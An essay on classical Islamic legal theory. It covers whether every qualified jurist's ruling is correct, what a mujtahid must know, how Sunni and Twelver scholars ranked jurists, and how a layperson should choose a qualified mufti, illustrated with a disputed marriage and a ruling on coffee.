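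A passage in the Qur'an (21:78–79) supports the two sides more evenly. David and Solomon judge a case about sheep that strayed into a field. God says that He made Solomon understand it, and that He gave both men judgment and knowledge. An infallibilist can stress that both men had knowledge, while a fallibilist can reply that only Solomon understood the case. Al-Amidi, a thirteenth-century fallibilist whom Namazi cites, suggested that David's knowledge may have been knowledge of how to derive the law, which someone can have and still judge a case wrongly.

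The Companions disagreed about inheritance, divorce and much else without accusing one another of sin. Al-Ghazali took their tolerance as a sign that they saw no error to condemn, while fallibilists thought they were forgiving one another's errors. Tolerance alone is weak evidence either way, since people tolerate both harmless differences and honest mistakes. But fallibilists could also point to Companions who spoke of error. When Abu Bakr interpreted an obscure word in the Qur'an's inheritance verses, he reportedly said that if his answer was right it was from God, and if it was wrong it was from himself and Satan. An infallibilist can reply that he may have feared he had overlooked a text, but he doesn't seem to have thought that his best effort would make his answer true.

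Infallibilists also quoted a saying in which the Prophet compares his Companions to stars and promises guidance to anyone who follows any of them. Al-Shatibi and the Twelver scholar Rida Sadr objected that the report is weak. Sadr added that it would make the most ignorant Companion as good a guide as the most learned.

Jurists often compared ijtihad to a traveller's estimate of the direction of prayer. Muslims must pray facing the Kaaba, the shrine in Mecca. Two travellers far from the city look at the stars, the wind and the mountains and arrive at different directions. Each must pray in the direction he thinks correct, and neither may adopt the other's. Al-Shafi'i used the case in his *Risala* as a model of ijtihad. Fallibilists take it to show that two people can both do their duty even though at least one of them is wrong, since the Kaaba is in only one place and they are facing different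 directions.

Al-Ghazali agreed that one traveller misses the Kaaba, but said that this traveller had still done his duty, which was to face where he believed it to be. The analogy helps the fallibilist only if a ruling, like the Kaaba, exists before anyone looks for it, which is what the two sides disagreed about. It does show that fallibilism is coherent, since a person can be obliged to act on a false belief. Unlike the jurists, the travellers may reach a town and learn which way Mecca lies. In the prevailing Shafi'i view, a man who becomes certain that he faced the wrong way must repeat his prayer, while Hanafis accept his original prayer.

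### Al-'Anbari: could theologians all be right too?

Al-'Anbari (d. 785), a judge in Basra, extended the slogan to theology. The ninth-century writer Ibn Qutayba reports that when someone asked al-'Anbari about those who believed in free will and those who believed that God determines every act, he said both were right, because the first group had declared God free of injustice and the second had exalted His power. Some later jurists supposed that he meant only disputes among Muslims, since otherwise he would have had to say that Jews and Christians were right too.

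The infallibilists were as eager to reject this as anyone. Al-Ghazali's defence of legal infallibilism depends on the idea that God can command different things of different people, but facts don't vary from person to person. The world cannot be eternal for one thinker and created for another, and the same is true of whether human beings act freely.

By "correct," al-'Anbari may have meant only that a sincere inquirer is free of blame. The Twelver jurist al-'Allama al-Hilli (1250–1325), whom Namazi quotes, reads both him and the Mu'tazili writer al-Jahiz this way, but rejects this milder claim too. He argues that God made it a duty to seek knowledge in these matters and supplied a proof, so a person who gets them wrong has not yet done his duty. This argument is convincing only if everyone who looks for the proof can find it, and some people who try hard evidently do not. Ibn Taymiyya later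 excused sincere errors in theology as well as in law, without calling them true.

### The marriage again

For a fallibilist, the woman who married without her guardian is either married or not, whatever any jurist thinks. If the Shafi'is are right, she and her husband have been living together without a valid marriage. But they followed a qualified mufti in good faith, so God will not punish them.

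For an infallibilist, the marriage is valid under the Hanafi's ruling and invalid under the Shafi'i's, and no further fact settles whether it is valid. This is harder to accept for a marriage than for gypsum, because a marriage involves several people. Fallibilists imagined a woman who marries one man without her guardian and is then given by the guardian to another. If both rulings are true, she seems to be lawful to two husbands. Al-Ghazali would send such disputes to a judge. He observed that fallibilists need the judge too, since they also tell each jurist to act on his own view.

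By the standard of al-Ghazali's added chapter, though, much of this dispute has a single correct answer. The Prophet either said the words in the report about guardians or did not, and the verb "marry" in Qur'an 2:230 presumably has an intended meaning. The Hanafi analogy with buying and selling could more plausibly allow two correct answers, but texts outrank it.

For a fallibilist, it matters which jurist a layperson asks, because a better jurist is more likely to find the right answer. If every mujtahid's answer is true, she seems free to take whichever she likes, and al-Baqillani did let her choose even when she thought one mufti more learned. Al-Ghazali disagreed, and in the chapter that Arabi and colleagues include, he tells her to follow the one she believes superior. Even an "infallible" mujtahid can overlook a decisive text or stop before he has done his utmost, and the more learned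 man is less likely to do either. Al-Ghazali's layperson therefore has to choose her mufti with some care, much as a fallibilist's does.

The two doctrines differ more over what she risks once she has chosen well. For infallibilists, a mufti's ruling is mistaken only if he was unqualified, careless or unaware of a decisive text, and another jurist could discover any of these and explain it to her. Fallibilists add that even a learned and careful mufti may have given her a false answer that no living jurist can prove false. She cannot detect such a mistake, and God will not hold it against her, but the possibility still gives her a reason for caution. If her father is willing, he can marry her to the same man in a second ceremony, and then neither school will object to the marriage.

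## The eleventh to sixteenth centuries: what a jurist had to know, and the ranks below full competence

Both fallibilists and infallibilists defended only qualified jurists, not laypeople who guessed at the law. Legal theorists therefore had to say what a mujtahid must know. They also had to decide what to do about jurists who knew a great deal but did not meet every requirement, because these jurists handled much of the everyday legal work.

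### Two lists, and what a jurist could look up

According to *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?*, al-Basri's *Mu'tamad* is the earliest complete work of legal theory in print that lists a mujtahid's qualifications. Al-Basri says a mujtahid must know the Qur'an and the Prophet's example, and must investigate how each report was transmitted and whether its transmitters are trustworthy. The mujtahid must also know enough Arabic to tell a metaphor from a literal statement and a general term from a particular one, and must know the rules of abrogation, by which a later text cancels an earlier one. Above all, he must be able to reason by analogy.

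Al-Basri adds that a jurist must know local custom, because God's law has to meet the needs of human life. The jurist must also know God's attributes, because someone who misunderstands God may misread His intentions. Al-Basri also forbids jurists to reopen a case that someone has already settled, so in practice they must learn the existing rulings of at least their own school.

A jurist who wanted to decide for himself whether the marriage without a guardian was valid would need most of this knowledge, including the rules of abrogation, since a later text might have cancelled one that the schools cite.

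Al-Ghazali requires much the same knowledge but specifies how much of each subject is enough. In *Al-Ghazālī on the Essentials of Interpretative Autonomy (Ijtihād)*, a translation of the relevant chapter of *al-Mustasfa*, he says that a jurist must know about 500 verses of the Qur'an, or roughly one in twelve. He need not memorise them if he knows where to find them. The translator notes that Ibn al-'Arabi, whose question had prompted al-Ghazali's letter on taqlid, counted 364 legal verses, while Ibn al-Qayyim counted 150. These totals differ partly because some jurists also draw rulings from verses that seem to be about belief.

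There are thousands of legal reports, but al-Ghazali again requires only that the jurist own a corrected copy of a collection such as Abu Dawud's and know which chapter to open. Two fifteenth-century jurists, Ibn al-Humam and Ibn Amir al-Hajj, later reduced the number of reports a jurist needed to 1,200.

He also does not have to learn every point of consensus. Before giving a fatwa, he checks that it agrees with the view of some recognised scholar, or that the case is so new that no earlier scholar discussed it. Both answers about the marriage would pass this check, since each is the view of a whole school.

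Al-Ghazali names reason as the fourth source of law, where most Sunni lists have analogy. By reason he means the presumption that people have no obligation until a text, or an analogy from a text, imposes one. A jurist facing a new case starts from that presumption and looks for something to overturn it.

To use these sources, the jurist also needs four skills. He must know what counts as a proof. He must know Arabic, though he need not know it as well as the great grammarian al-Khalil. He must be able to show that nothing has abrogated the particular text he is using, and he must be able to tell reliable reports from unreliable ones.

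Al-Ghazali makes his largest concession on this last skill. By his time the chains of transmitters had grown so long that checking every person in them took a great deal of work. He lets the jurist accept the reports in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, two ninth-century scholars, because they knew the transmitters they relied on. He admits that this is taqlid. For other reports, the jurist may rely on a specialist's approval of a transmitter once he is satisfied that the specialist's standards are sound. So even a full mujtahid follows other people on some of the facts he reasons from, but he is still a mujtahid because he draws the legal conclusion himself.

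Al-Ghazali removes two other subjects from the requirements. A jurist needs firm faith but not formal theology, which the Companions never studied. Someone who held his creed by taqlid could in principle be a mujtahid in law, although al-Ghazali thinks that anyone who has studied the Qur'an closely enough to qualify will have met its arguments for God. A mujtahid also does not need to know earlier jurists' rulings, because ijtihad produced those rulings. Al-Ghazali concedes, however, that students in his own day learned ijtihad by working through them.

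These concessions support Hallaq's conclusion that the requirements were fairly easy to meet, but they mostly reduce what the jurist has to memorize. He can use a reference book to find the report about guardians and a critic's opinion of its transmitters. He still has to decide for himself whether the report restricts the verse or the verse limits the report, because if he looked that up, he would be following whoever wrote the answer.

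Al-Shatibi later put more weight on this kind of judgment. According to *The Conditions of Al-Mujtahid between Grounding and Renewal* (Rabab'a and Rahhal, 2019), he set fewer conditions but added a detailed knowledge of the law's purposes. His conditions were not necessarily easier to meet, since he also wanted a mujtahid to know Arabic as well as al-Khalil did.

### What Twelver jurists added

Twelver jurists adopted the language of ijtihad later than Sunnis. In *The Principle of Ijtihad in Islam*, Mutahhari thinks it very likely that al-'Allama al-Hilli was the first Twelver to use the word with approval. Ergüven's study of Twelver works on ijtihad, *Câferîler'de İctihâd Ehliyetinin Şartları* (2020), instead names al-'Allama's teacher, al-Muhaqqiq al-Hilli (d. 1277). Al-'Allama also had Sunni teachers, and Ergüven finds some of al-Ghazali's phrases in Twelver books.

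The lists therefore overlap. Al-'Allama arranged the requirements under eight headings, and later authors used as many as fourteen. Most Twelver jurists require knowledge of Arabic, logic, some theology, the Qur'an, the reports and their transmitters, legal theory and points of consensus, as well as a trained ability to apply principles to cases. Many also require knowledge of earlier jurists' rulings. Analogy, which Twelvers reject, is not required.

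Some of the shared headings cover different material. Twelver reports record the words and deeds of the Prophet, his daughter Fatima and the twelve Imams, so a Twelver mujtahid must master the teaching of more people. He also studies the transmitters as a separate discipline, whereas Sunni authors usually treat this as part of the study of reports. Many Twelver jurists accept a report from a reliable transmitter who was not a Twelver, and al-Kulayni's *al-Kafi*, their most respected collection, has 1,118 such reports. Several recent authorities also advise a mujtahid to read Sunni law. They reason that Sunni opinions from the Imams' lifetimes may preserve traces of the Imams' teaching and can help him reconcile conflicting reports.

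Ergüven shows why jurists needed grammar with the Qur'an's instructions for washing before prayer (5:6). The verse tells believers to wash their faces and hands and to wipe their heads, and then adds "and your feet". Sunni jurists connect the feet with the washing and Twelver jurists connect them with the wiping, so their followers perform this daily rite differently.

The requirement to know logic was more controversial. Its opponents observed that even a child can draw a conclusion from two premises, and that the Imams' companions derived rulings without studying logic. Its defenders, including the twentieth-century jurist Khomeini, wanted a mujtahid to know enough formal logic to recognise an invalid argument.

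Since the seventeenth century, Twelver authors have also listed helpful but optional sciences. Medicine shows which illnesses excuse a person from fasting, astronomy helps fix the beginning of a month, and arithmetic is useful for dividing an estate. A mujtahid who lacks them can ask a specialist without losing his rank.

The trained ability is the hardest requirement to test. Most Twelver authors think it comes from long practice, but Mirza Qummi considered it a gift from God that study can only strengthen. Bihbahani and others listed temperaments that spoil it, such as arguing for the sake of argument, being unable to abandon a mistaken view and constantly changing one's mind. They compared a jurist who gives fatwas rashly to a reckless doctor who kills his patients, but thought that one who was too cautious would never manage to give a practical answer. Among Sunni authors, al-Nawawi similarly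 requires a mufti to have a jurist's cast of mind as well as learning, and the modern writer Zaydan remarks that knowing Arabic and all its metres does not make a man a poet.

### Learned but not upright

Al-Ghazali also requires a mujtahid to avoid sins that would damage his moral standing, but only if others are to rely on his fatwa. A sinner can still reason well about the law, and his own conclusions apply to him.

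Al-Nawawi makes the same distinction in *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, a chapter condensing three earlier books on muftis. He reports agreement that a person of bad character may not give fatwas, but adds that such a person must use his own reasoning when a question arises in his own life. If a jurist who takes bribes concludes after careful study that a marriage without a guardian is invalid, he may not contract such a marriage himself. The woman in the marriage case, however, may not rely on his word. His reasoning may be sound, but she can't inspect it, and his honesty is her only assurance that he has reported it truthfully.

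Al-Nawawi holds that the better view is that a layperson may accept a fatwa from a mufti who seems upright, even if nobody has examined his private conduct, because only judges have the means to look further.

Ibn al-Salah (d. 1245), a Shafi'i who taught in Damascus, compared a mufti to someone who transmits a report. Kinship and enmity do not disqualify a mufti, because he states a general rule, whereas a court may reject a witness who is related to one of the parties. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century Shafi'i, made an exception for a mufti who shows hostility towards a particular person in a fatwa, which then carries no weight against that person.

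Jurists disagreed about how far a mufti's theology affected his standing. Al-Saymari accepted fatwas from members of deviant sects if their errors did not amount to unbelief or wickedness. Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi rejected fatwas from anyone who insulted the first generations of Muslims, which excluded many Shi'is. Twelver Shi'is have their own conditions for a jurist whom laypeople follow. According to WikiShia, an online encyclopedia, these include being a man and a Twelver.

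### Competent in one part of the law

Al-Nawawi requires the full range of knowledge only from a mufti who answers questions on the whole law. A man who has mastered only the rites of pilgrimage, or only the law of inheritance, may give fatwas on that subject. Al-Ghazali had already defended this arrangement, which is called partial ijtihad.

His example was a famous inheritance case. A woman dies and leaves a husband, a mother, three half-siblings on her mother's side, and full brothers and sisters. The caliph 'Umar gave the husband one half, the mother one sixth and the half-siblings one third. These shares add up to the whole estate, so the full siblings received nothing. When the same situation arose two years later, the full siblings objected that even if their father were a donkey, they still had the same mother as the half-siblings. 'Umar let them share the half-siblings' third.

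Al-Ghazali says that a jurist who knows inheritance law thoroughly can choose between 'Umar's two rulings even if he has never studied the reports on intoxicating drinks or marriage without a guardian. Those reports have no bearing on the problem.

Some jurists rejected partial ijtihad altogether. Al-Basri and Ibn al-Sabbagh, an eleventh-century Shafi'i, allowed it only for inheritance, whose texts and principles they considered separate from the rest of the law. They thought other areas were too closely connected for a jurist to master one alone.

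Even inheritance may be less separate than they supposed. If the dead woman had married without her guardian, the specialist would have to judge whether the marriage was valid, using the reports that al-Ghazali set aside. If the Shafi'is are right, it was not valid, and the man inherits nothing as her husband. His half of the estate then goes to her full siblings, who no longer need their argument about the donkey.

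Al-Ghazali could answer that the specialist should ask someone else for a ruling on the marriage and then divide the estate. The mujtahid he describes relies on al-Bukhari and Muslim in much the same way. This works if the specialist notices that his answer depends on another subject. Al-Ghazali requires a mufti to distinguish what he knows from what he doesn't, and reports that Malik, when asked forty questions, answered "I don't know" to thirty-six. But a partial mujtahid may not realise that a text from an unfamiliar area restricts his rule, and so not know to ask. The objection is therefore a reason for him to consult other jurists, but hardly a reason to bar him from the subject he knows best. Al-Nawawi considers partial ijtihad valid in every area of law.

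### Ibn Rushd's reply to Tangier

Partial ijtihad divides competence by subject. Jurists also ranked one another by how much of the reasoning they could do themselves. The ranks are easiest to compare if a jurist of each rank faces the same new question, such as whether coffee is lawful. The founders of the schools left no ruling on coffee, which keeps people awake without making them drunk.

The earliest ranking of jurists that Hallaq found (*Authority, Continuity, and Change in Islamic Law*, 2001) is in a fatwa by Ibn Rushd of Cordoba (d. 1126), the leading Maliki jurist of his day and the grandfather of the philosopher Averroes. According to Hallaq, the jurists of Tangier wrote to Ibn Rushd a year before his death because they could not settle an argument among themselves. They asked what qualifications a Maliki mufti needed "in these times of ours", and whether the decisions of a judge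 who practised taqlid were valid if his region had no mujtahid.

Ibn Rushd divided the Maliki jurists into three groups:

- Some had memorised the opinions of Malik and his associates without being able to tell strong opinions from weak ones. They could use this knowledge in their own affairs but could not give fatwas to anyone else. If they found several opinions on a point, they were in the same position as a layperson. None of this would help them with coffee.
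- Others understood the school's principles and could see which opinions agreed with them, but could not derive a new ruling. They could give fatwas on matters that Maliki doctrine already covered. If someone asked them about coffee, they would have to refer the question to a mujtahid.
- A third group could reason from the Qur'an, the reports and consensus. A jurist at this level would investigate coffee for himself, without being bound by Malik's opinions, and the questioner would be following him.

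A jurist entered the highest group when both he and the other jurists of his community recognised his ability. Ibn Rushd added that a mufti's qualifications "do not change with the changing of times", so he held the founder of the school and a mujtahid of his own century to the same standard.

Hallaq infers that Ibn Rushd placed ordinary judges in the middle group. They could apply settled Maliki law, but for a new question they had to write to a qualified mufti, in another city if necessary. If a judge decided such a question himself, his judgment was open to review. The rule that a verdict ends a dispute therefore did not protect judgments that went beyond the judge's competence.

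### Al-Nawawi's version of Ibn al-Salah's scheme

About a century later, Ibn al-Salah produced a more detailed ranking, which al-Nawawi (d. 1277) adopted. It begins with the independent mufti, who belongs to no school. He would start from the texts, ask why they forbid wine, and decide whether coffee shares the cause. Anyone who acted on his answer would be following him. Al-Nawawi says there had been no such mufti for a long time. Every other mufti in the ranking is attached to a school's founder, usually al-Shafi'i for these two writers.

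The most capable is a mujtahid who uses al-Shafi'i's method because he has examined it and thinks it is the best. Al-Sinji described himself and his colleagues this way and insisted that they had not imitated al-Shafi'i. This mujtahid would also go back to the texts about coffee, and his fatwa would carry the same weight as an independent mufti's. Ibn al-Salah doubted that many jurists had reached this level. He thought most had not completely mastered the necessary sciences and so still depended on al-Shafi'i to some extent.

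The next rank is the restricted mujtahid, who knows legal theory and can derive rulings but is often weak in Arabic or in the study of reports. He treats al-Shafi'i's rulings much as al-Shafi'i treated the revealed texts. To rule on coffee, he would look for a ruling by al-Shafi'i on something similar and extend it, or reason from al-Shafi'i's general principles. Hallaq adds that where the founder has already ruled, this mujtahid must accept the ruling and should not look for evidence against it. Even if he found the Hanafi reading of Qur'an 2:230 persuasive, he would have to tell the woman that her marriage was invalid.

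The questioner's position is less clear here. Al-Juwayni held that someone who acts on the restricted mujtahid's new ruling is following al-Shafi'i. But Ibn al-Salah noted that Shafi'is disagreed about whether they could attribute such a ruling to their founder, and he preferred the view that they could not. Al-Shafi'i gave no opinion on coffee, so the questioner can follow him only in the sense that she relies on his principles. She also relies on the later jurist to apply them correctly, and either man could be wrong.

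Ibn al-Salah suggested that restricted mujtahids might be more capable than the founders in some respects, because they inherited principles that the founders had to work out for themselves.

Below them are jurists who know the school's doctrine and its evidence and can defend one opinion against another, but are less skilled at deriving rulings. Many of them wrote the books that later generations learned the law from. They too could reason about coffee by analogy with the school's existing rulings, though their fatwas covered new cases less fully.

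The last regular mufti in the scheme is the transmitter. He remembers most of the school's doctrine, understands it and can find the rest in books, but he is weak in proof and analogy. He may extend a ruling to a new case only if he can see without much thought that it does not differ from the old one, or if it plainly falls under an established principle. For example, if his books permit a drink made from another roasted seed with the same effects, he could permit coffee. If the comparison required argument, he would have to decline to answer. When he does answer, he speaks for the school, and the questioner follows its founder.

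Al-Nawawi also considers a man who has studied only a book or two. A layperson should go to him only if she cannot reach a proper mufti in her own town or another. He may then read her the answer to her exact question from a trustworthy book, and she follows the founder whose doctrine the book records. He may not draw an analogy, even one that seems perfect to him, so he cannot answer a question the book doesn't cover, such as one about coffee.

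Al-Juwayni and others said that even an expert in legal theory could not give fatwas if he knew too little of the school's rulings, and that he had to ask a mufti when he needed a ruling himself.

Several Shafi'is went further and forbade anyone who practised taqlid to give fatwas, while al-Qaffal allowed it. Ibn al-Salah thought the prohibition applied only to a man who presented a borrowed answer as his own, and that such a man should instead say that al-Shafi'i's doctrine is such-and-such. This tells the questioner whose reasoning she is relying on.

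### Ibn Kamal Pasha's seven ranks

Ibn Kamal Pasha (d. 1533), the Ottoman Empire's chief mufti, ranked the jurists of the Hanafi school. According to *Ibn Kemal's Tabakâtu'l Fukahâ and Its Evaluation*, he did so at the request of Sultan Selim I, to promote legal unity and stability in the empire. Where the school's authorities disagreed, the ranking showed whose opinion should take priority.

*Tabaqat Saniyya*, a biographical dictionary of Hanafi jurists, quotes Ibn Kamal's descriptions of the lower ranks in full. The last column of the table is an inference from what al-Nawawi and al-Juwayni say about whom a questioner follows, except for the bottom row, which reflects Ibn Kamal's warning.

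| Rank | What the jurist can do | His answer about coffee | Whom the questioner follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Founders, such as Abu Hanifa | Sets the principles and derives rulings from the sources | Derives a ruling from the texts | The founder |
| 2. Abu Yusuf, al-Shaybani | Uses Abu Hanifa's principles but may reject his rulings | Derives a ruling by those principles | The pupil himself |
| 3. Al-Khassaf, al-Tahawi, al-Sarakhsi | Solves cases that Abu Hanifa did not address | Derives a ruling, but may not depart from Abu Hanifa's principles or rulings | Abu Hanifa, on al-Juwayni's view |
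| 4. Al-Razi | Explains unclear statements by the founder or his pupils | Answers only if such a statement might cover coffee | The author of the statement |
| 5. Al-Quduri, al-Marghinani | Chooses between existing opinions | Waits until earlier jurists have answered, then prefers one answer | Abu Hanifa, through the jurist whose answer he prefers |
| 6. Authors of the standard manuals | Recognises strong and weak opinions and leaves out the weak | Reports the stronger existing answer | The same |
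| 7. Jurists who can do none of this | Collects whatever he finds | May repeat any answer, sound or not | A man whom Ibn Kamal warns people not to follow |

A jurist of the fifth rank might justify choosing one opinion by saying that it is more reliably transmitted or easier on people. So he exercises some judgment, although Ibn Kamal classes him as a muqallid. Jurists who practise taqlid therefore range from skilled lawyers to men who, in Ibn Kamal's words, cannot tell left from right.

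The ranking became standard in the school, but the nineteenth-century Tatar scholar al-Marjani found inaccuracies in it, and other Hanafis developed his criticism (Shagaviev and Yamaliev 2018, *Klassifikatsiya razryadov fakikhov khanafitskogo tolka*). *Ibn Kemal's Tabakâtu'l Fukahâ and Its Evaluation* argues that recent critics overlook what the Ottoman courts needed. Those needs explain why Ibn Kamal drew up the ranking, but they do not show that he ranked each jurist correctly.

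Assigning each jurist a single rank may be a mistake. Hallaq points out that Ibn Kamal himself connects al-Karkhi with both the third and fourth ranks, and al-Marghinani with the fourth and fifth. An accomplished jurist might derive a ruling on a rare question but mostly repeat settled doctrine. On this reading, the ranks describe kinds of work, and a questioner needs to know which kind produced her answer.

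Ibn Kamal compared jurists of the seventh rank to people gathering firewood in the dark, an image he took from al-Shafi'i, and pronounced woe on them and everyone who follows them. Ibn al-Salah was more lenient towards a man with one or two books, but allowed him only to read out an exact answer from a reliable text. A villager who hears a ruling on her marriage may be unable to tell which of these two kinds of men gave it.

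## The thirteenth century: how a layperson finds a qualified mufti

Like the villager, anyone who cannot judge legal reasoning has to judge who is good at it, and is at fault for choosing carelessly. Al-Isfarayini held that if someone loses property by acting on an unqualified man's fatwa, the man owes no compensation, because the questioner should not have asked him.

Shafi'i jurists wrote manuals on the problem, including an early one by al-Saymari (d. 996) that is now lost. *İbnü’s-Salâh’ın Müftü ve Müsteftînin Uyacağı Âdâb/Kurallar Hakkındaki Görüşleri* (Çinar, 2020) identifies Ibn al-Salah's as the first systematic manual to survive, with twenty rules for muftis and ten for questioners. Al-Nawawi drew on these two manuals and a book by al-Khatib al-Baghdadi for *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*. He also recorded where earlier jurists disagreed and often which side he took.

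Al-Nawawi first requires a layperson who needs a ruling to search for somebody known to be qualified, and to travel if her town has nobody. Some early Muslims travelled for days and nights to settle one question.

### Posts, reputation and a man's own word

Al-Nawawi taught at a college in Damascus, but he does not let a layperson rely on a man's teaching post or standing among scholars. He gives no reason, but a plausible one is that a professor may teach grammar or hadith and still be unfit to give fatwas.

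Ibn Hamdan, a Hanbali of the same century, states the rule in nearly the same words. The Humble I's *Taqlid & Madhhabs*, a modern essay, quotes him but still ranks a post at a respected institution second among five signs of a mufti, below the testimony of established scholars and above general reputation. This ranking makes sense where colleges appoint people for their skill in law, but a layperson may not know whether her local college does.

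Relying on reputation was more controversial. Al-Nawawi allows a layperson to ask a man well known as a qualified mufti. A later Shafi'i, whom he does not name, objected that fame among laypeople may have begun with a fraud. He argued that a claim, however widely repeated, gives knowledge only if it goes back to something somebody perceived. Laypeople cannot perceive that a man reasons well about abrogation, so a thousand who praise him may all be repeating one rumour. The objector would rely only on the man's own statement that he was qualified.

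The objector presumably had an upright man in mind, who knows what he has studied and would not lie about it. Otherwise, the man's own word would seem to be worse evidence than fame. Al-Nawawi makes the same assumption when he replies that a man of trusted piety who gives fatwas in public is in effect telling people he is qualified, so the layperson already has his word.

Neither argument covers the honest man who overrates himself. Two early jurists, Sufyan ibn 'Uyayna and Sahnun, warned that those boldest in giving fatwas know the least. A layperson can watch for some warning signs. Al-Nawawi forbids her to consult a mufti known for negligence, which includes answering before thinking and bending the rules to help friends or hurt enemies. A quick answer alone is little evidence of negligence, though, since the mufti may have worked it out when someone asked him the same question earlier.

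### Who may vouch for a mufti

A layperson may also ask around. Al-Shirazi held that she could accept one upright person's word that a man was qualified. Ibn al-Salah added that the informant must know enough to tell real from doubtful expertise. He would not let her rely on a few other laypeople, because people often deceive them. His condition is reasonable, since an honest neighbour can recommend a charlatan. But it makes her task harder, because she has to judge the informant's knowledge as well as his honesty.

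Malik reportedly gave no fatwas until seventy people had testified that he was fit to do so. In another version, he first asked people more learned than himself, and said that nobody should consider himself qualified for anything without doing the same. Al-Khatib, who transmits these reports, died nearly three centuries after Malik, so the exact number is open to some doubt. Whatever the number, the practice offers a remedy for the honest man who overrates himself, because learned colleagues can notice gaps in his knowledge that neither he nor the public can see.

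Practising muftis also checked one another. A questioner could collect several muftis' answers on one sheet. Al-Saymari told muftis to strike out any answer there by an unqualified man, even without the questioner's permission, and allowed them to scold the questioner for asking him. If a mufti did not recognise a name, he was to ask about it, and he could refuse to write beside it.

A layperson's search for a qualified mufti could fail because some unqualified men came to dominate the giving of fatwas through rank or deception. Ibn al-Salah made an exception for such cases. If a good mufti feared trouble from striking out such a man's answer, and questioners would suffer if the mufti withdrew, he could write his own answer beside it, provided the other answer contained no serious mistake. Ibn al-Salah called this the lesser of two evils.

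Al-Khatib gave the ruler a duty to vet muftis too. The ruler should confirm those who are fit, bar those who are not, and threaten to punish them if they issue fatwas again. To find out who is fit, he should ask the scholars of his time and rely on the trustworthy ones. Because the ruler enforces the scholars' judgment, his vetting can protect a layperson from a man they have already exposed, but it cannot correct their mistakes. It also depends on the ruler, who may have his own reasons to silence a mufti.

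### Must she find the most learned?

If several muftis are qualified, most Shafi'is, including the school's Iraqi branch, let a layperson ask any of them. They reasoned that all of these muftis are competent and that the law excuses laypeople from ijtihad, including the work of comparing scholars. Al-Nawawi thought this view was stronger and that early Muslims had followed it. Daw Khalid (2021), in *The Issue of Imitating the Preferred*, likewise concludes that a layperson may follow a less learned mufti when a better one is available. He argues that the Companions let people do so without objection and that fatwas need to be easy to obtain. *The Humble I* puts the number of Companions who gave fatwas at about 150, and they cannot all have been equally learned.

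Ibn Surayj, al-Qaffal and al-Qadi Husayn disagreed. They granted that laypeople cannot weigh proofs, but thought that they could weigh people, by making inquiries and looking at the evidence of a man's circumstances. (Twelver jurists also tell laypeople to follow the most learned, and *A Code of Practice For Muslims in the West* forbids them to ask anyone without expertise who he is.)

Ibn al-Salah took a middle position. A layperson need not search for the best mufti, but if she learns that one is more trustworthy, she must follow him, just as a jurist must prefer the stronger of two proofs. If one mufti is more learned and the other more scrupulous, she follows the more learned. Oddly, a layperson can keep her freedom to choose by not inquiring, but the rule does stop her from consulting a mufti she believes is worse in order to get the answer she wants.

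Al-Ghazali defended the muqallid's search for the best jurist in the letter to Ibn al-'Arabi that Yusuf translates, and likened it to the mujtahid's search for the best opinion. He compared the muqallid to a traveller who needs a good doctor in a strange land. The traveller listens to what people say, notices where most of them go, or asks one or two people he trusts, until he is satisfied. Al-Ghazali was discussing the choice between the founders of schools, and thought a person might choose Malik or al-Shafi'i because his parents spoke highly of that founder. After choosing, the follower must accept all the founder's rulings, because he is in no position to say that the founder erred on a particular point.

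Ibn al-Qayyim also used the example of doctors. In a passage published as *Seek out the Best Physician* (2016), he cites a report from Malik's *Muwatta* in which two men came to examine a wounded person, and the Prophet asked which of them was more skilled in medicine. Ibn al-Qayyim draws from this the lesson of seeking out the most skilled expert in every science and craft. The report shows that looking for the better expert is sensible, but not that it is a duty. It also gives little help with how to tell who is better, because the Prophet simply asked the two men, and they replied by asking whether medicine was any use.

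The comparison is weaker than it looks because a doctor's patients recover or die, so a crowd at his door may know something about his skill. Even these outcomes can mislead. In a book on testing doctors, which circulated in Arabic as *Kitab Jalinus mihnat afdal al-atibbaʾ*, the Greek physician Galen warned against condemning a doctor for a failed forecast. The doctor may have predicted recovery on the seventh day, only for another doctor to treat the patient so badly that the illness lasted until the eleventh.

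But a mufti's questioners see no comparable result. Neither the woman who married without her guardian nor her neighbours will find out in this life whether God regards her as married. A mufti may be popular only because he gives easy answers. According to Iqra Online's *taqlid is following a jurist like consulting a physician*, a professor at the University of Isfahan has rejected the comparison as a false analogy. It still seems to work for the simpler task of avoiding quacks. Al-Shatibi, whom the Humble I quotes, used it that way when he wrote that a layperson may not follow a man he knows, or even suspects, lacks the necessary knowledge, just as a sick man should not put himself in the hands of someone he knows is no doctor.

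Jurists had the same argument about schools. Some let a layperson ask muftis of any school. Others told him to adopt one school, because he would otherwise collect the easiest rulings from each. Al-Nawawi sets out the stricter case in his manual and says that the layperson should not simply keep his parents' school, although al-Ghazali had accepted parents' praise as evidence. He then argues that the layperson will choose al-Shafi'i if he thinks about it, because al-Shafi'i came after Abu Hanifa and Malik, examined their work and improved on it, and nobody after him reached his rank. Without that last claim, the argument would favour Ahmad ibn Hanbal, who came later still, and a layperson has little reason to accept the claim from a Shafi'i. *Juristic Principles Concerning the non-Mujtahid Part 4* (al-Shithri, 2013), a modern treatise, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It states that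 a layperson need not join a school, and that most scholars say he may not, since he cannot understand its technical terms.

### Three candidates in one town

Suppose the woman in the marriage case lives in a town with three candidates. One is a professor at the college, another answers questions for a crowd near the market every morning, and the third is an old jurist who receives few visitors.

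She thinks of the professor first, because everyone respects the college. His post does not prove that he is a qualified mufti, so she asks what he teaches. She learns that he teaches grammar and that nobody has known him to give a fatwa. He may be competent, but she has no evidence of it and must look elsewhere.

The market mufti meets al-Nawawi's standard, since the whole town knows him as a mufti and thinks he is upright. By that standard, she could put her question to him without checking further. The unnamed Shafi'i who distrusted fame would have her ask the man whether he is qualified, and he says he is. He answers people quickly, and she can't tell whether this is carelessness or long practice.

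A cloth merchant then tells her that the old jurist is better. The merchant is honest, which would satisfy al-Shirazi, but he has never studied law, so Ibn al-Salah would disregard his opinion. She finds a man who spent ten years as a law student. He considers both muftis qualified and the old jurist more learned. He also remembers the Shafi'i ruling on guardians and its proof. But in al-Nawawi's view, a layperson who knows the proof of a single ruling may not give fatwas on it, so she cannot treat his answer as a fatwa.

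Most Shafi'is would have let her end her search at the market. Ibn Surayj would have made her continue until she had compared the two muftis. Ibn al-Salah would have required her to follow the old jurist once she believed the former student.

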